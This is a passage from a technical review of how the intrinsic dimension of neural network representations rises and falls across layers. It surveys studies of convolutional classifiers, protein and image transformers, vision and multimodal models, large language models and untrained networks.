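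A convolutional network in the same survey lacked the usual hump in measured dimension. Magai trained this VGG, with 32 filters per layer, to tell ten people apart by their faces, using ArcFace, a training objective that places each face on a sphere and pulls pictures of the same person together. The hump did appear when the task was to distinguish real faces from photographs of faces held up to fool a camera. The training objective may explain the difference, but the task changed too, so we can't tell from this comparison which change removed the hump.

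## Do image and protein transformers show the same profile?

A transformer splits its input into a sequence of tokens and represents each one as a vector. A token can be an image patch, a single pixel, or one amino acid in a protein. The network is a stack of identical blocks. In each block, a self-attention step passes information between the tokens, and a small fully connected network then processes each token's vector separately. The block adds its results to the vectors it received, so the vectors keep the same length throughout the network.

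When all of a transformer's layers have the same width, changes in width can't cause a rise in the estimated ID. The same is true of Magai's convolutional networks with equal blocks.

Transformers also often differ in their training task. Many learn to predict parts of the data instead of labels, which is called self-supervised training. For example, a model might fill in hidden amino acids in a protein, or predict the next pixel of an image from the earlier ones. By its last layer, a classifier can discard everything about a photograph except the category, but a model that predicts pixels has to keep more information than that.

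### Models that predict amino acids and pixels

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured intrinsic dimension in two families of self-supervised transformers. ESM-2 models are protein language models trained to fill in hidden amino acids in sequences from a large database. Image GPT (iGPT) models treat an image as a row of pixels and predict each pixel from the ones before it. To shorten these rows, the developers of iGPT reduced the colours to 512 and shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32, 48 and 64 pixels a side for the small, medium and large models.

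Valeriani and colleagues passed 25,299 proteins through ESM-2 and 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 categories, through iGPT. A layer's full output varies in size with the length of the protein, and even the smallest iGPT produces 524,288 numbers per layer for each image (1,024 vectors of 512 numbers). The researchers therefore averaged the vectors over all positions, which leaves one vector per protein or image. They applied TwoNN to a quarter of the data, about 6,300 proteins or 22,500 images, because the estimates depended less on sample size between an eighth and a half of the data. They also found that TwoNN's assumption of constant density held, on average, out to the sixth neighbour, which is sufficient because TwoNN uses only the nearest two.

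| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Width | Estimated ID at the early peak | Low point after the peak | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 12 | 480 | about 20 | 5 to 7 | rise toward the input's ID |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 | 5 to 7 | rise toward the input's ID |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 | 5 to 7 | rise toward the input's ID |
| iGPT small | 76 million | 24 | 512 | about 25 | no separate valley | fall to near the input's ID |
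| iGPT medium | 455 million | 36 | 1,024 | 28 | about 22 | second, lower peak, then a fall |
| iGPT large | 1.4 billion | 48 | 1,536 | 32 | about 22 | second, lower peak, then a fall |

In ESM-2, the peak takes up roughly the first third of the network. The estimate then drops quickly to a plateau spanning more than half of the layers and climbs again near the output. Valeriani and colleagues found the same peak, plateau and final climb in four other protein models (ESM-1b, ESM-1v, ProtBert and ProtT5-XL-U50), which differ in architecture, size and training data.

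The height of the plateau hardly depends on model size. Valeriani and colleagues take this as a sign that it reflects the proteins themselves, in particular the number of independent ways they have varied through evolution. They cite an earlier study that measured distances between proteins directly, by aligning their sequences, and found an ID of 6 to 12. This range agrees only loosely with the plateau values, overlapping them between 6 and 7, but both are far below the values at the peak.

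The smallest iGPT's profile has a single hump, much like that of a convolutional classifier. In the two larger models, the estimate falls to its minimum at a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.4, climbs gradually to a second peak near the end, and falls again. Doimo calls the large model's profile a "double hunchback". In all three models, the estimate at the output is close to the estimate at the input.

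The early peak grows with model size in both families. The three ESM-2 models processed the same proteins, so a difference in input can't explain the growth. The iGPT evidence is weaker because the larger models also received larger images, and the extra detail could have raised the peak.

All these peaks are far below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found in VGGs and ResNets. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that the smaller embedding dimension may be part of the reason. The shrunken images and the averaging over positions probably also matter, since averaging lowered the estimates in a convolutional network they tested, though it did not remove the hump.

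The nearest neighbours change as the ID changes. In the first 40% of ESM-2's layers, each block keeps only about half of a protein's nearest neighbours from the block before. On the plateau, the larger models keep more than 90%. In iGPT the share rises from about 70% around the early peak to about 90% afterwards. In both families the neighbours change substantially again in the last layers, which shows that the second rise in ESM-2's ID is more than a small drift in the estimate. ResNet-152 kept about 95% of the neighbours at each layer, even through its ID peak. Some of this difference comes from depth, because a network with 33 blocks has to change the representation more in each block than a network with 153 layers does in each layer.

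### Why the estimate might rise again

Valeriani and colleagues compare these models to autoencoders, networks that compress an input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild it. A transformer has no narrow layer, but it may learn to process inputs in two similar stages. The layers up to the valley would produce a compact summary of the protein or image, and the remaining layers would turn that summary back into particular amino acids or pixels.

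The final step of ESM-2 scores each of the 20 or so amino acids at every position. Two proteins with a common ancestor may lie close together on the plateau but still need very different scores, because their sequences differ. The last layers then have to amplify differences that were small on the plateau. This makes the representations vary in more directions, so the estimated intrinsic dimension rises. A classifier doesn't need this step, so its profile would match only the first part of the curve.

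The network must still hold the details at the valley, because the later layers have no other source for them. They may survive in the vectors of individual positions, where averaging hides them, or in variations too small to affect the distances between neighbours. A plateau at an intrinsic dimension of 5 to 7 therefore doesn't mean that 5 to 7 numbers would be enough to rebuild a protein.

The estimate should also end near its starting value. Before the first block, an average over positions mainly reflects how often each amino acid or colour occurs and contains almost nothing about their order. At the output, the vector at each position has to specify an amino acid or a pixel again, so the average should again mostly reflect those frequencies. iGPT predicts the next pixel rather than the current one, but the same reasoning applies because shifting a row of pixels by one place hardly changes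 its average.

The ID would then rise or fall in the last layers depending on whether the input's ID, to which it returns, is higher or lower. In ESM-2, the plateau lies well below the input's ID, so the ID rises in the last layers. In the larger iGPTs, it falls from a second peak. Valeriani and colleagues note that differences in brightness and the reduction in resolution can change the ID of the input images considerably, which would explain why the two families end differently.

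Two findings support this account. Neighbours most often share a label in the valley, for both images and proteins. And the intrinsic dimension of 22 in iGPT is within the range of 13 to 24 that Valeriani and colleagues cite for the last hidden layer of convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, as one would expect if a classifier stops where the valley begins. The second comparison is rough, because the classifiers received full-size photographs and the iGPTs received tiny ones.

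This account remains an interpretation, because two clouds of points can have the same ID and be arranged differently. Matching values at the input and output therefore don't show that the network has restored anything. The smallest iGPT also doesn't fit the account easily. It learned the same task as the others but has no second peak, so either the task alone isn't enough to produce one or a network with 24 blocks and 32-pixel images has too little to rebuild. A cleaner test would train one architecture twice on the same images, once to predict pixels and once to predict labels. Valeriani and colleagues propose comparing the valley with models trained on labels, partly to find out what the second peak is for.

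### Vision transformers that don't rebuild the image

If rebuilding the input causes the second rise, transformers that learn some other task should show a single hump. Vision transformers (ViTs) allow a rough check. A ViT cuts an image into patches, typically 16 pixels a side, and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a class token, which collects information about the whole image. Some ViTs learn from labels. CLIP and its relatives learn to match images with their captions. The DINO models learn without labels or captions, mainly by training one network to match another's output on different views of the same image.

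Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, used TwoNN to estimate ID on 80,000 ImageNet photographs in five large ViTs. The models were a standard ViT trained on labels, CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP and DINOv2, which together cover all three kinds of training. In all five, the estimated ID tended to rise over the first half of the network and fall toward the last few layers. Models trained with and without labels had the same profile, so training without labels isn't enough to produce a second rise.

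Basile and colleagues, however, measured the output of each self-attention head separately, not the representation of a whole layer. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and its representation is the sum of everything that the heads and the fully connected networks have added so far. That sum can vary in more directions than any one head's output, so its ID could keep rising after the ID of the heads has begun to fall. Their result also depends on using a nonlinear estimator, since the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of a head's variance kept growing up to the output.

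Schulte and Rügamer estimated ID across the layers of a standard base-size ViT and two sizes of DINOv3, base and large. They passed 5,000 ImageNet photographs through each model and used the class token's vector as the representation. The estimated ID increased in the early layers, as it did in the convolutional networks and language models they studied.

With a class token, some of this increase is unavoidable. The token starts as the same vector for every image, so the cloud is initially a single point with an ID of zero, and all of its variation comes from self-attention in the following blocks. An early rise in the class token's ID therefore shows that information is flowing in from the patches, but doesn't show that the representation of the whole image has become more complex. The same caution applies less strongly to the averaged vectors of Valeriani and colleagues, which contain almost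 no information about order until self-attention has mixed the positions.

*Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (Roschmann, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) places the highest ID around the middle of the network. The study turned recordings such as heartbeats, from 128 datasets, into greyscale pictures and passed them through frozen ViTs. It averaged the vectors over all tokens and ran TwoNN at every layer. It also trained a simple classifier on each layer. In each model, the layer that gave the best classification had the highest or second-highest estimated ID. This was layer 14 of 33 in CLIP (a relative depth of about 0.42), layer 12 of 28 in SigLIP 2, another model trained on images and captions (about 0.43), and layer 17 of 25 in DINOv3 (about 0.68).

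All three models peak later than the relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4 that Ansuini and colleagues found for convolutional networks, and DINOv3 peaks much later. DINOv3's training, which includes predicting hidden parts of images, might explain its late peak, but the three models also differ in size and training data. None of them was trained on pictures of this kind, so the peaks could come at different depths for ordinary photographs.

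*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the training task affects dimension, although it measures how many linear directions in a layer are enough to recover geometric properties of a scene, such as the orientation of surfaces, rather than ID. In DINOv2, eight directions did nearly as well as the complete vector in every layer up to the eleventh. Models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image spread the same information over more directions, which fits the idea that reconstruction requires higher-dimensional representations. But a layer's representations can have a high ID even if eight directions are enough for one task, so we can't infer from this result whether the estimated ID rises again near the output.

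### Multimodal and diffusion models

Multimodal language models process text and images in a single transformer, and their curves are much less uniform. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026), the dimension of Cambrian's visual representations stays low in the early layers and rises only around the transition from the middle to the deep layers. In EVE, it starts rising earlier. The dimension of the text representations starts high and declines in Cambrian, but can peak around the middle layers in EVE. The study used a threshold-based measure of dimension, so its values aren't comparable with TwoNN estimates.

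Cambrian is a "concatenation" model, which joins image features to the text, while EVE is a "native" model, which handles both within one network. If image features have already passed through a separate vision network, the first layer of the language model is not the first layer of visual processing, and any early hump may have occurred in the vision network. This would explain Cambrian's flat start, but nobody has confirmed it by estimating intrinsic dimension across the layers of both networks.

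Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), in *MLLM-Microscope*, used TwoNN on LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. The estimate for text tokens dropped sharply within the first few layers and then settled at around 20. The estimate for image tokens was consistently higher in OmniFusion than in LLaVA-NeXT, which they attribute to the more elaborate network that prepares OmniFusion's images. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) covers six models and describes another pattern, in which image tokens stabilize early while the ID of text tokens alternately grows and shrinks.

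These results don't contradict those from ESM-2 and iGPT, because the points represent different things. In the ESM-2, iGPT and ViT studies, each point was a whole protein or image. Mussabayev and Mussabayev treated each token as a point, and their 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens came from only 16 examples, so their point clouds mostly show how the words or patches within a few inputs differ.

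There is no comparable curve for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, Kvinge, Brown and Godfrey (2023) measured ID at only two places in the network, its narrowest layer and its output, which are too few to show a rise followed by a fall.

Intrinsic dimension rises early in all the protein and vision transformers measured with one point per input, and then falls in both ESM-2 and iGPT. The profile after the fall seems to depend on the training task. The estimate rises a second time in all seven protein models and the two larger iGPTs, all of which learned to predict pieces of their own input. Basile and colleagues found a single hump in models trained on labels, captions or agreement between views, but only for the outputs of individual heads. Because the two groups of studies differ in what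 they measured as well as in how the models learned, the evidence for the early rise is stronger than the evidence linking the second rise to the training task.

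## What profile do large language models show?

A large language model is a transformer that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Researchers usually represent each text by the vector at its last token, which the model also uses to predict the next token.

The vector comes from the residual stream, the running sum that each block adds to. The sum begins as the last token's embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up for that token. Block $\ell$ then updates it:

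$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after block $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of self-attention, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the small fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Two texts that end in the same token start with the same last-token vector, unless the model also adds a vector for the token's position. These vectors separate only when self-attention brings in information from the earlier words. Some rise in ID over the first few layers is therefore unavoidable, as it is for the class token of a vision transformer.

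In protein models and iGPT, the estimated ID often rises a second time near the output. If learning to predict pieces of the input causes this second rise, language models should show it too.

### Five models on short passages

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models come from different families but all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so depth and width can't explain differences between their curves.

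Cheng and colleagues drew their texts from BookCorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, books, code and research papers). From each collection, they took 50,000 different passages of 20 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word. The passages could stop in the middle of a sentence. The researchers split each set of passages into five groups of 10,000, estimated the ID of each group separately, and averaged the results.

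For each model and collection, they plotted the GRIDE estimate against neighbour rank for several layers, looked for a plateau by eye, and used one pair of ranks for all layers. In eight of the fifteen combinations, they compared the 32nd and 64th neighbours. The pairs ranged from the 16th and 32nd neighbours to the 128th and 256th.

Halving or doubling the neighbour ranks barely changed the curves. This check is useful but covers only a narrow range of distances. At an intrinsic dimension of 10, the 64th neighbour is about 15% farther away than the 16th.

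The estimated IDs were on the order of ten, hundreds of times smaller than the width. All five models had a clear peak in ID. In Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, the peak started around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 (relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6). In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23 (0.53 to 0.72).

These ranges show where the hump starts and ends, not where it peaks. Cheng and colleagues placed the end at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the falling curve begins to level off. They placed the start at the same height on the rising side. A different convention would move both limits by some layers, but it wouldn't remove the gap between OPT and the other four models.

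OPT is the only one of the five models that adds a fixed vector for each position and uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. It was also trained on different data. Five models are too few to tell which of these differences delays the peak.

All five models also had a second peak near the output. It was lower than the main peak in four of them and equally high in OLMo. The second peak fits the idea that a network trained to predict pieces of its input has to expand its representation again before the output. Cheng and colleagues did not study this peak further, so its presence is their only evidence for this idea.

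The main peak appeared at nearly the same layers for all three collections. It was lower for BookCorpus in every model, perhaps because this collection contains only novels in lower-case letters and so resembles the models' training data least. Mixing in information from earlier words can't fully explain the peak, because the ID stays low at every layer when the words are in random order.

Twenty words is very short for a language model, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement with 128-token passages, but only for Pythia and OPT on the Pile. The results were very similar, so the peak is not limited to short snippets, although 128 tokens is still no more than a paragraph.

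The profile kept its shape in Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters, measured on WikiText, and the peak grew with model size, as it does in ESM-2 and iGPT. The developers trained all the Pythia models on the same data in the same order, so this comparison isolates the effect of model size better than the one between iGPT models, where image size also changed.

The peak ID rose much more between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters than between 6.9 and 12 billion. The width also grew more in the first step, from 2,560 to 4,096, than in the second, from 4,096 to 5,120. But Cheng and colleagues note that the peak doesn't grow in proportion to the width, and suggest that the ID levels off as models get wider.

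### Which passages are neighbours at the peak?

As with ResNet-152, one can ask whether a point keeps its neighbours from layer to layer. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a quantity called information imbalance. For each passage $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j$ in layer $A$. Then look up where $j$ ranks among the neighbours of $i$ in layer $B$, counting the nearest as 1. Averaging this rank over all $N$ passages gives $\bar{r}_B$, and dividing by half the number of passages gives the information imbalance:

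$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{\bar{r}_B}{N/2}$$

With 10,000 passages, if nearest neighbours in layer $A$ are ranked at random in layer $B$, their average rank there is about 5,000, which gives $\Delta \approx 1$. If every passage keeps its nearest neighbour, $\Delta$ is 0.0002. A value of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500.

The measure depends on direction. Suppose $A$ records the latitude and longitude of a set of towns and $B$ records only the longitude. Towns that are close in $A$ are also close in $B$, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is small. But two towns with the same longitude can lie on different continents, so $\Delta(B \to A)$ is large.

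In language models, $\Delta$ from a layer back to the first layer has a local maximum around the peak in intrinsic dimension. Passages that are neighbours at the peak are therefore mostly far apart in the first layer. This resembles ResNet-152, where an image's neighbours at the peak were unrelated to its neighbours in pixel space. The pattern is less clear in OLMo.

Passages that are neighbours at the peak also soon stop being neighbours. For each layer, Cheng and colleagues counted how many of the layers directly after it had a $\Delta$ of at most 0.1, and this count drops at the peak.

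They then compared different models on the same passages. $\Delta$ is low between the peak layers of any two models, so these layers place roughly the same passages near one another. This holds even for OPT, whose peak starts about ten layers later than in the other models. The similarity is a good reason to treat OPT's late peak as the same phenomenon as the earlier peaks.

Pythia and OPT have the highest estimated IDs. Their peak layers predict neighbours in the other models better than the other models predict theirs, just as the two coordinates in the towns example predict the single one better than the reverse. Between Pythia and OPT, $\Delta$ is small in both directions.

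Two findings weaken the evidence from these comparisons. First, layers outside the peaks can also have a low $\Delta$ between models. Second, the result depends somewhat on the measure. Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives, including the neighbourhood overlap used on ResNet-152. Only linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between points in two layers, gave interpretable results, and these broadly agreed with the results from $\Delta$.

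### A replication with a weaker fall

Schulte and Rügamer repeated the measurement on 10,000 WikiText prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-6.9B. The Llama and Mistral models are later releases than those Cheng and colleagues used. Schulte and Rügamer averaged their six GRIDE estimates instead of choosing one scale. The farthest estimate compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours.

The estimated intrinsic dimension rose in all three models, mainly in the early layers, and fell only slightly in later layers. An independent team has therefore reproduced the rise, but the size of the fall is less certain.

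The averaging may account for some of this difference. For Llama and Mistral on WikiText, Cheng and colleagues compared the 64th and 128th neighbours, which are farther out than any pair in the average. Their check suggests that using the 32nd and 64th instead would change little. But the average also includes much closer neighbours, where noise has more influence.

Schulte and Rügamer deliberately used the same kind of text, the same token position and the same family of estimators as the earlier study. They also found the rise, which shows that the result is reproducible but is weaker evidence that it would appear under a different design.

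The final layer behaves differently from the rest because these models apply an extra normalisation step there. This step changes the vectors drastically, and their average length jumps in Llama and Mistral but drops in Pythia. A sudden change in intrinsic dimension at the last layer may therefore result from this step rather than from the blocks' computation.

### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

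These two studies used passages of ordinary text with no task attached. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) instead used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model has to answer each question with the letter A, B, C or D.

Doimo and colleagues compared two ways of improving a model's accuracy on the test. Few-shot prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts some solved questions from the same subject before the new one in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on solved questions. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, until the accuracy was about the same as with five examples in the prompt.

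They used GRIDE, with the 16th and 32nd neighbours, to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors for the prompt's last token. They took these vectors just after the normalisation step at the start of each block, so they are rescaled copies of the residual stream. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. Clusters are again density peaks, and core points are those that clearly belong to one cluster.

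| Condition | Estimated ID at the peak | Clusters in the first half | Share of core points in the first half | Estimated ID near the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no examples | 14 | fewer than 40 | about 0.2 | rises again |
| Original model, five examples | 16.5 | 60 to 70 | about 0.6 | keeps falling gradually |
| Fine-tuned model, no examples | 21 | fewer than 40 | about 0.2 | rises again |

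The intrinsic dimension starts at 2.5 after the first self-attention step, peaks around layer 16 of 32, and drops sharply over the next three layers. The low start would be expected if the prompts all end in the same words, as they usually do in this test. The last token then has the same embedding for every question, and its representations begin to differ only when self-attention adds information from the question.

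The differences in peak height are too large to be sampling error. With about 9,000 points, even TwoNN would have a standard deviation of only about 1%, and GRIDE is more precise when it uses more distant neighbours. The arrangement of the points could still affect the comparison. With five examples, the clusters closely match the subjects. In all but two of the clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions come from a single subject.

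A cluster then contains about 140 questions on average, so the 32 nearest neighbours of a question are mostly on the same subject. The estimate for five examples therefore describes how questions vary within a subject, while the estimate for no examples describes a cloud in which subjects are more mixed. The two estimates may differ partly for this reason, even if the ID within each subject is similar.

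Fine-tuning raised the peak from 14 to 21, while five examples raised it only to 16.5. The two methods reached about the same accuracy, so the height of the peak can't depend only on how well the model answers the questions.

The last column of the table shows that the original model produces the second rise, near the output, only for prompts without examples. Its weights are the same with and without examples, so training on next-token prediction can't be enough to produce the rise for every input.

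One possible reason is that the examples show that a single letter should follow, so the model has fewer continuations to represent. But the fine-tuned model has also learned to answer with a letter, and its ID still rises again. The examples also make the prompt much longer, which may have effects that the 128-token test on Pythia and OPT would not reveal.

Doimo and colleagues studied six models (Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Mistral-7B) and found a similar profile in most of them. The peak was less evident in the Llama-2 family and absent in Llama-2-7B, the least accurate of the family. The number of clusters in Llama-2-7B still dropped about halfway through the network, so a language model can reorganise its representations in the middle layers without a visible peak in ID.

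### The layer where the answer becomes readable

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) conducted the largest survey, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*. It covers 28 models with publicly released weights and up to 13 billion parameters, including the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Phi, Gemma, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia families. They turned ten existing datasets into multiple-choice questions and shuffled the options so that a model couldn't succeed by favouring one letter.

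| Question set | Task | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Name the topic of a news item | 7,600 | 4 |
| MMLU humanities | Answer a subject question | 4,705 | 4 |
| MMLU other | Answer a subject question | 3,242 | 4 |
| MMLU social sciences | Answer a subject question | 3,077 | 4 |
| MMLU STEM | Answer a science or mathematics question | 3,018 | 4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Judge whether a sentence is positive | 1,066 | 2 |
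| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,043 | 2 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 1,000 | 2 |
| COLD | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 1,000 | 2 |
| SST2 | Judge whether a sentence is positive | 872 | 2 |

Joshi and colleagues used TwoNN after discarding the largest 10% of the ratios, GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours, and the Levina-Bickel estimator with 12 to 24 neighbours. They averaged the Levina-Bickel estimates both directly and through their reciprocals. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37.

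Intrinsic dimension (ID) was measured at each layer for both the residual stream $h_\ell$ and the MLP output $m_\ell$. The ID of the MLP output clearly rose to a peak at a middle depth and then fell. The ID of the residual stream changed more smoothly and tended to move in one direction.

The two curves can differ because $m_\ell$ is only one part of the sum $h_\ell$, and single attention heads in a vision transformer can differ from the whole layer for the same reason. Suppose one block adds a vector that varies in ten independent directions from question to question, and the next adds a vector that varies in only one. The ID of the additions falls from ten to one, but the ID of the sum can stay at ten or even rise, because the second block doesn't have to cancel what the first one added.

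A hump in the MLP outputs therefore doesn't directly replicate the hump that Cheng and colleagues found in the residual stream. The two studies seem to disagree about the residual stream. Using questions instead of ordinary passages can't fully explain the disagreement, because Doimo and colleagues also used MMLU questions and found a clear peak in Llama-3-8B. However, they measured after normalisation, which removes differences in vector length, and they pooled all 57 subjects into one cloud.

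The disagreement may also be a matter of degree. A curve can be smoother than the one for the MLP outputs and still have a low hump. Joshi and colleagues describe a "sharp peak" in the residual stream in their overview figure's caption, which doesn't fit easily with their main text.

They also used a technique known as the logit lens to find the layer at which the answer becomes readable. They took the residual stream after each block and applied the steps that normally follow the last block, a normalisation and a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The answer counts as readable at a layer if the correct letter gets the highest score, and the layer's accuracy is the share of questions for which this happens.

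In most models, accuracy starts to rise sharply at the ID peak of the MLP outputs or shortly after it. On COPA, the peak is sharp, and accuracy rises while the ID falls. On MMLU STEM, the ID curve is flatter and accuracy grows more steadily, but the steepest increase still comes after the peak. The ID curve has a hump only when the model's final accuracy is well above chance.

This order would make sense if the blocks before the peak collect many kinds of information about the question, while the blocks after it mostly add information that distinguishes one letter from another. The order doesn't show that the fall in ID produces the answer, and Joshi and colleagues call the relation correlational. The logit lens could also detect the answer later than it first appears, because a middle layer may already contain it in a form that the final matrix, which is trained to work on the last layer's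 vectors, can't read.

Joshi and colleagues found a different order when they gave Pythia models simple sums and products to complete, such as a number below 100 plus a number up to 50, without answer options. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise just after the ID of the residual stream had reached a low point, not a peak. So an answer does not always become readable at the ID peak. The relation depends on the task, or on whether one measures the residual stream or what a block adds to it, but both differ in this comparison.

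Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the ID of the last MLP output across the 28 models. This agrees with the results for Llama-3-8B, where examples raised the peak but removed the rise near the output. Examples seem to strengthen the contrast in ID between the middle and the end of the network.

As the number of examples increased to 50 on arithmetic, accuracy tended to rise and intrinsic dimension at the last layer tended to fall, especially in larger Pythia models. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception, and some smaller models became less accurate beyond a certain number of examples.

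### Which models the measurements cover

The profile varies with a model's size and family. Larger Pythia models have higher peaks, and Joshi and colleagues report that larger models tend to peak at an earlier relative depth and end at a lower ID. These trends do not carry over reliably from one family to another. The peak is less evident in the Llama-2 family, which includes a 70-billion-parameter model, and OPT peaks much later than four other models of nearly the same size.

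There is little evidence on how instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, affects the profile. The survey of 28 models includes the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, and Joshi and colleagues describe the hump in the MLP outputs as common across their models. The LoRA experiment shows that further training can raise the peak considerably, but the model was trained only to answer MMLU questions, which is much narrower than instruction tuning.

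These four studies cover only dense transformers, in which every token passes through all the weights of every block. They do not cover mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. The profile could differ there, because two texts with nearly equal vectors may go to different MLPs and end up far apart after a single block. The studies also do not cover state-space models, which replace self-attention with a fixed-size memory updated token by token.

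The largest model studied has 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2024. None is one of the later models trained to reason at length before answering, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer a question. The published profiles follow only the last token of a given text through the layers, so they don't show whether the peak moves, grows or disappears as a model writes.

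## Do untrained networks show the profile, and what does training change?

Most of the profiles so far come from trained networks processing data similar to their training data. A hump in such a profile could come from the architecture, the task, the data or a combination. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one and measuring again.

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are random. If its estimated ID also rises and falls across the layers, the architecture is enough to produce the profile. Training on random labels uses the same architecture and images, but the labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them. Shuffling the text given to a trained language model keeps the words but removes grammar and meaning. Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, show when the hump appears and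 which layers change first.

### Random weights in VGG-16

Ansuini and colleagues estimated ID across the layers of VGG-16 with random weights. The TwoNN curve was almost flat, and every layer had roughly the same low ID as the input images. A version of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 also had a flat curve before training. PC-ID, the count of principal components, had a similar profile in trained and untrained networks, so only the nonlinear TwoNN estimate distinguished them.

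At the start of the network, the estimated intrinsic dimension was similar with and without training. Training raised the estimate by a large amount in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer, just before the output.

To explain the flat curve, Ansuini and colleagues note that a random layer acts roughly like a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. Suppose a layer has $m$ inputs and $n$ units, and its weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2/m$. If two inputs differ by a vector $\delta$, each unit's response to them differs by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2|\delta|^2/m$. Adding the squares over all units gives

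$$|W\delta|^2 \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{m}\,|\delta|^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{2/n}\right)$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights and the last term is the typical random error. With 10,000 units, the error is about 1.4% of the squared distance, or 0.7% of the distance. The layer therefore multiplies all distances by nearly the same factor, which cancels in TwoNN's ratio of second to first neighbour distance.

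This works well when the ID is low, because the first two neighbour distances then differ by far more than 0.7%. At an ID of 100, they differ by only about 1%, and the same error could change the estimate noticeably.

VGG-16 also applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Two similar images mostly activate the same units, so ReLU removes about the same half of the coordinates from both and shortens all small distances by a similar factor. Larger distances shrink more. In a very wide random layer without biases (constants added to each unit's input), two input vectors at an angle $\theta$ produce outputs at an angle $\theta'$, where

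$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

An angle of 10 degrees becomes 9.8 degrees, while one of 90 degrees becomes about 71. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point, so the shrinking of large distances affects it much less.

The argument is less exact for convolutional layers. They apply the same few filters to every patch of the image, so the random errors don't average out as well as they would with independent weights. The argument makes the flat curve plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that other convolutional networks will have one.

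### The size of the initial weights

If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles every distance in its output. The ratios between distances stay the same, so the TwoNN estimate does too. The size of the initial weights matters more with a saturating activation function such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

With small weights, tanh is nearly linear and again preserves the ratios. With very large weights, almost every unit outputs a value close to −1 or 1. A unit then responds differently to two inputs only if the boundary between its two values passes between them. For inputs of equal length, this happens with probability $\theta/\pi$.

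The number of units that differ is therefore proportional to the angle between the inputs. Each such unit adds the same amount to the squared distance between the outputs, so the distance is proportional to the square root of the angle. If the second neighbour was twice as far as the first before the layer, it is 1.41 times as far afterwards. The logarithm of every such ratio halves, so the TwoNN estimate doubles. An estimate of 5 would become 10 after one such layer and 20 after two, and would keep doubling until the number of units or data points limited it.

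Random weights alone can thus raise the estimated ID. The true ID stays the same because even a very steep tanh is smooth, so a small enough neighbourhood keeps its original dimension. But the points in a finite sample are too far apart to show this.

In the theory of random networks, a network is "ordered" if small differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer and "chaotic" if they grow. For tanh layers of equal width, each layer multiplies a small squared distance by about $\sigma^2$ times the average squared slope of tanh. The network is ordered when this factor is below 1 and chaotic when above 1. A flat intrinsic-dimension curve from an untrained tanh network would therefore apply only to the weight sizes tested.

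Not all untrained ReLU networks have flat curves. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) found that convolutional layers tended to raise the local dimension in two classifiers even before training.

### Linear dimension falls in random networks

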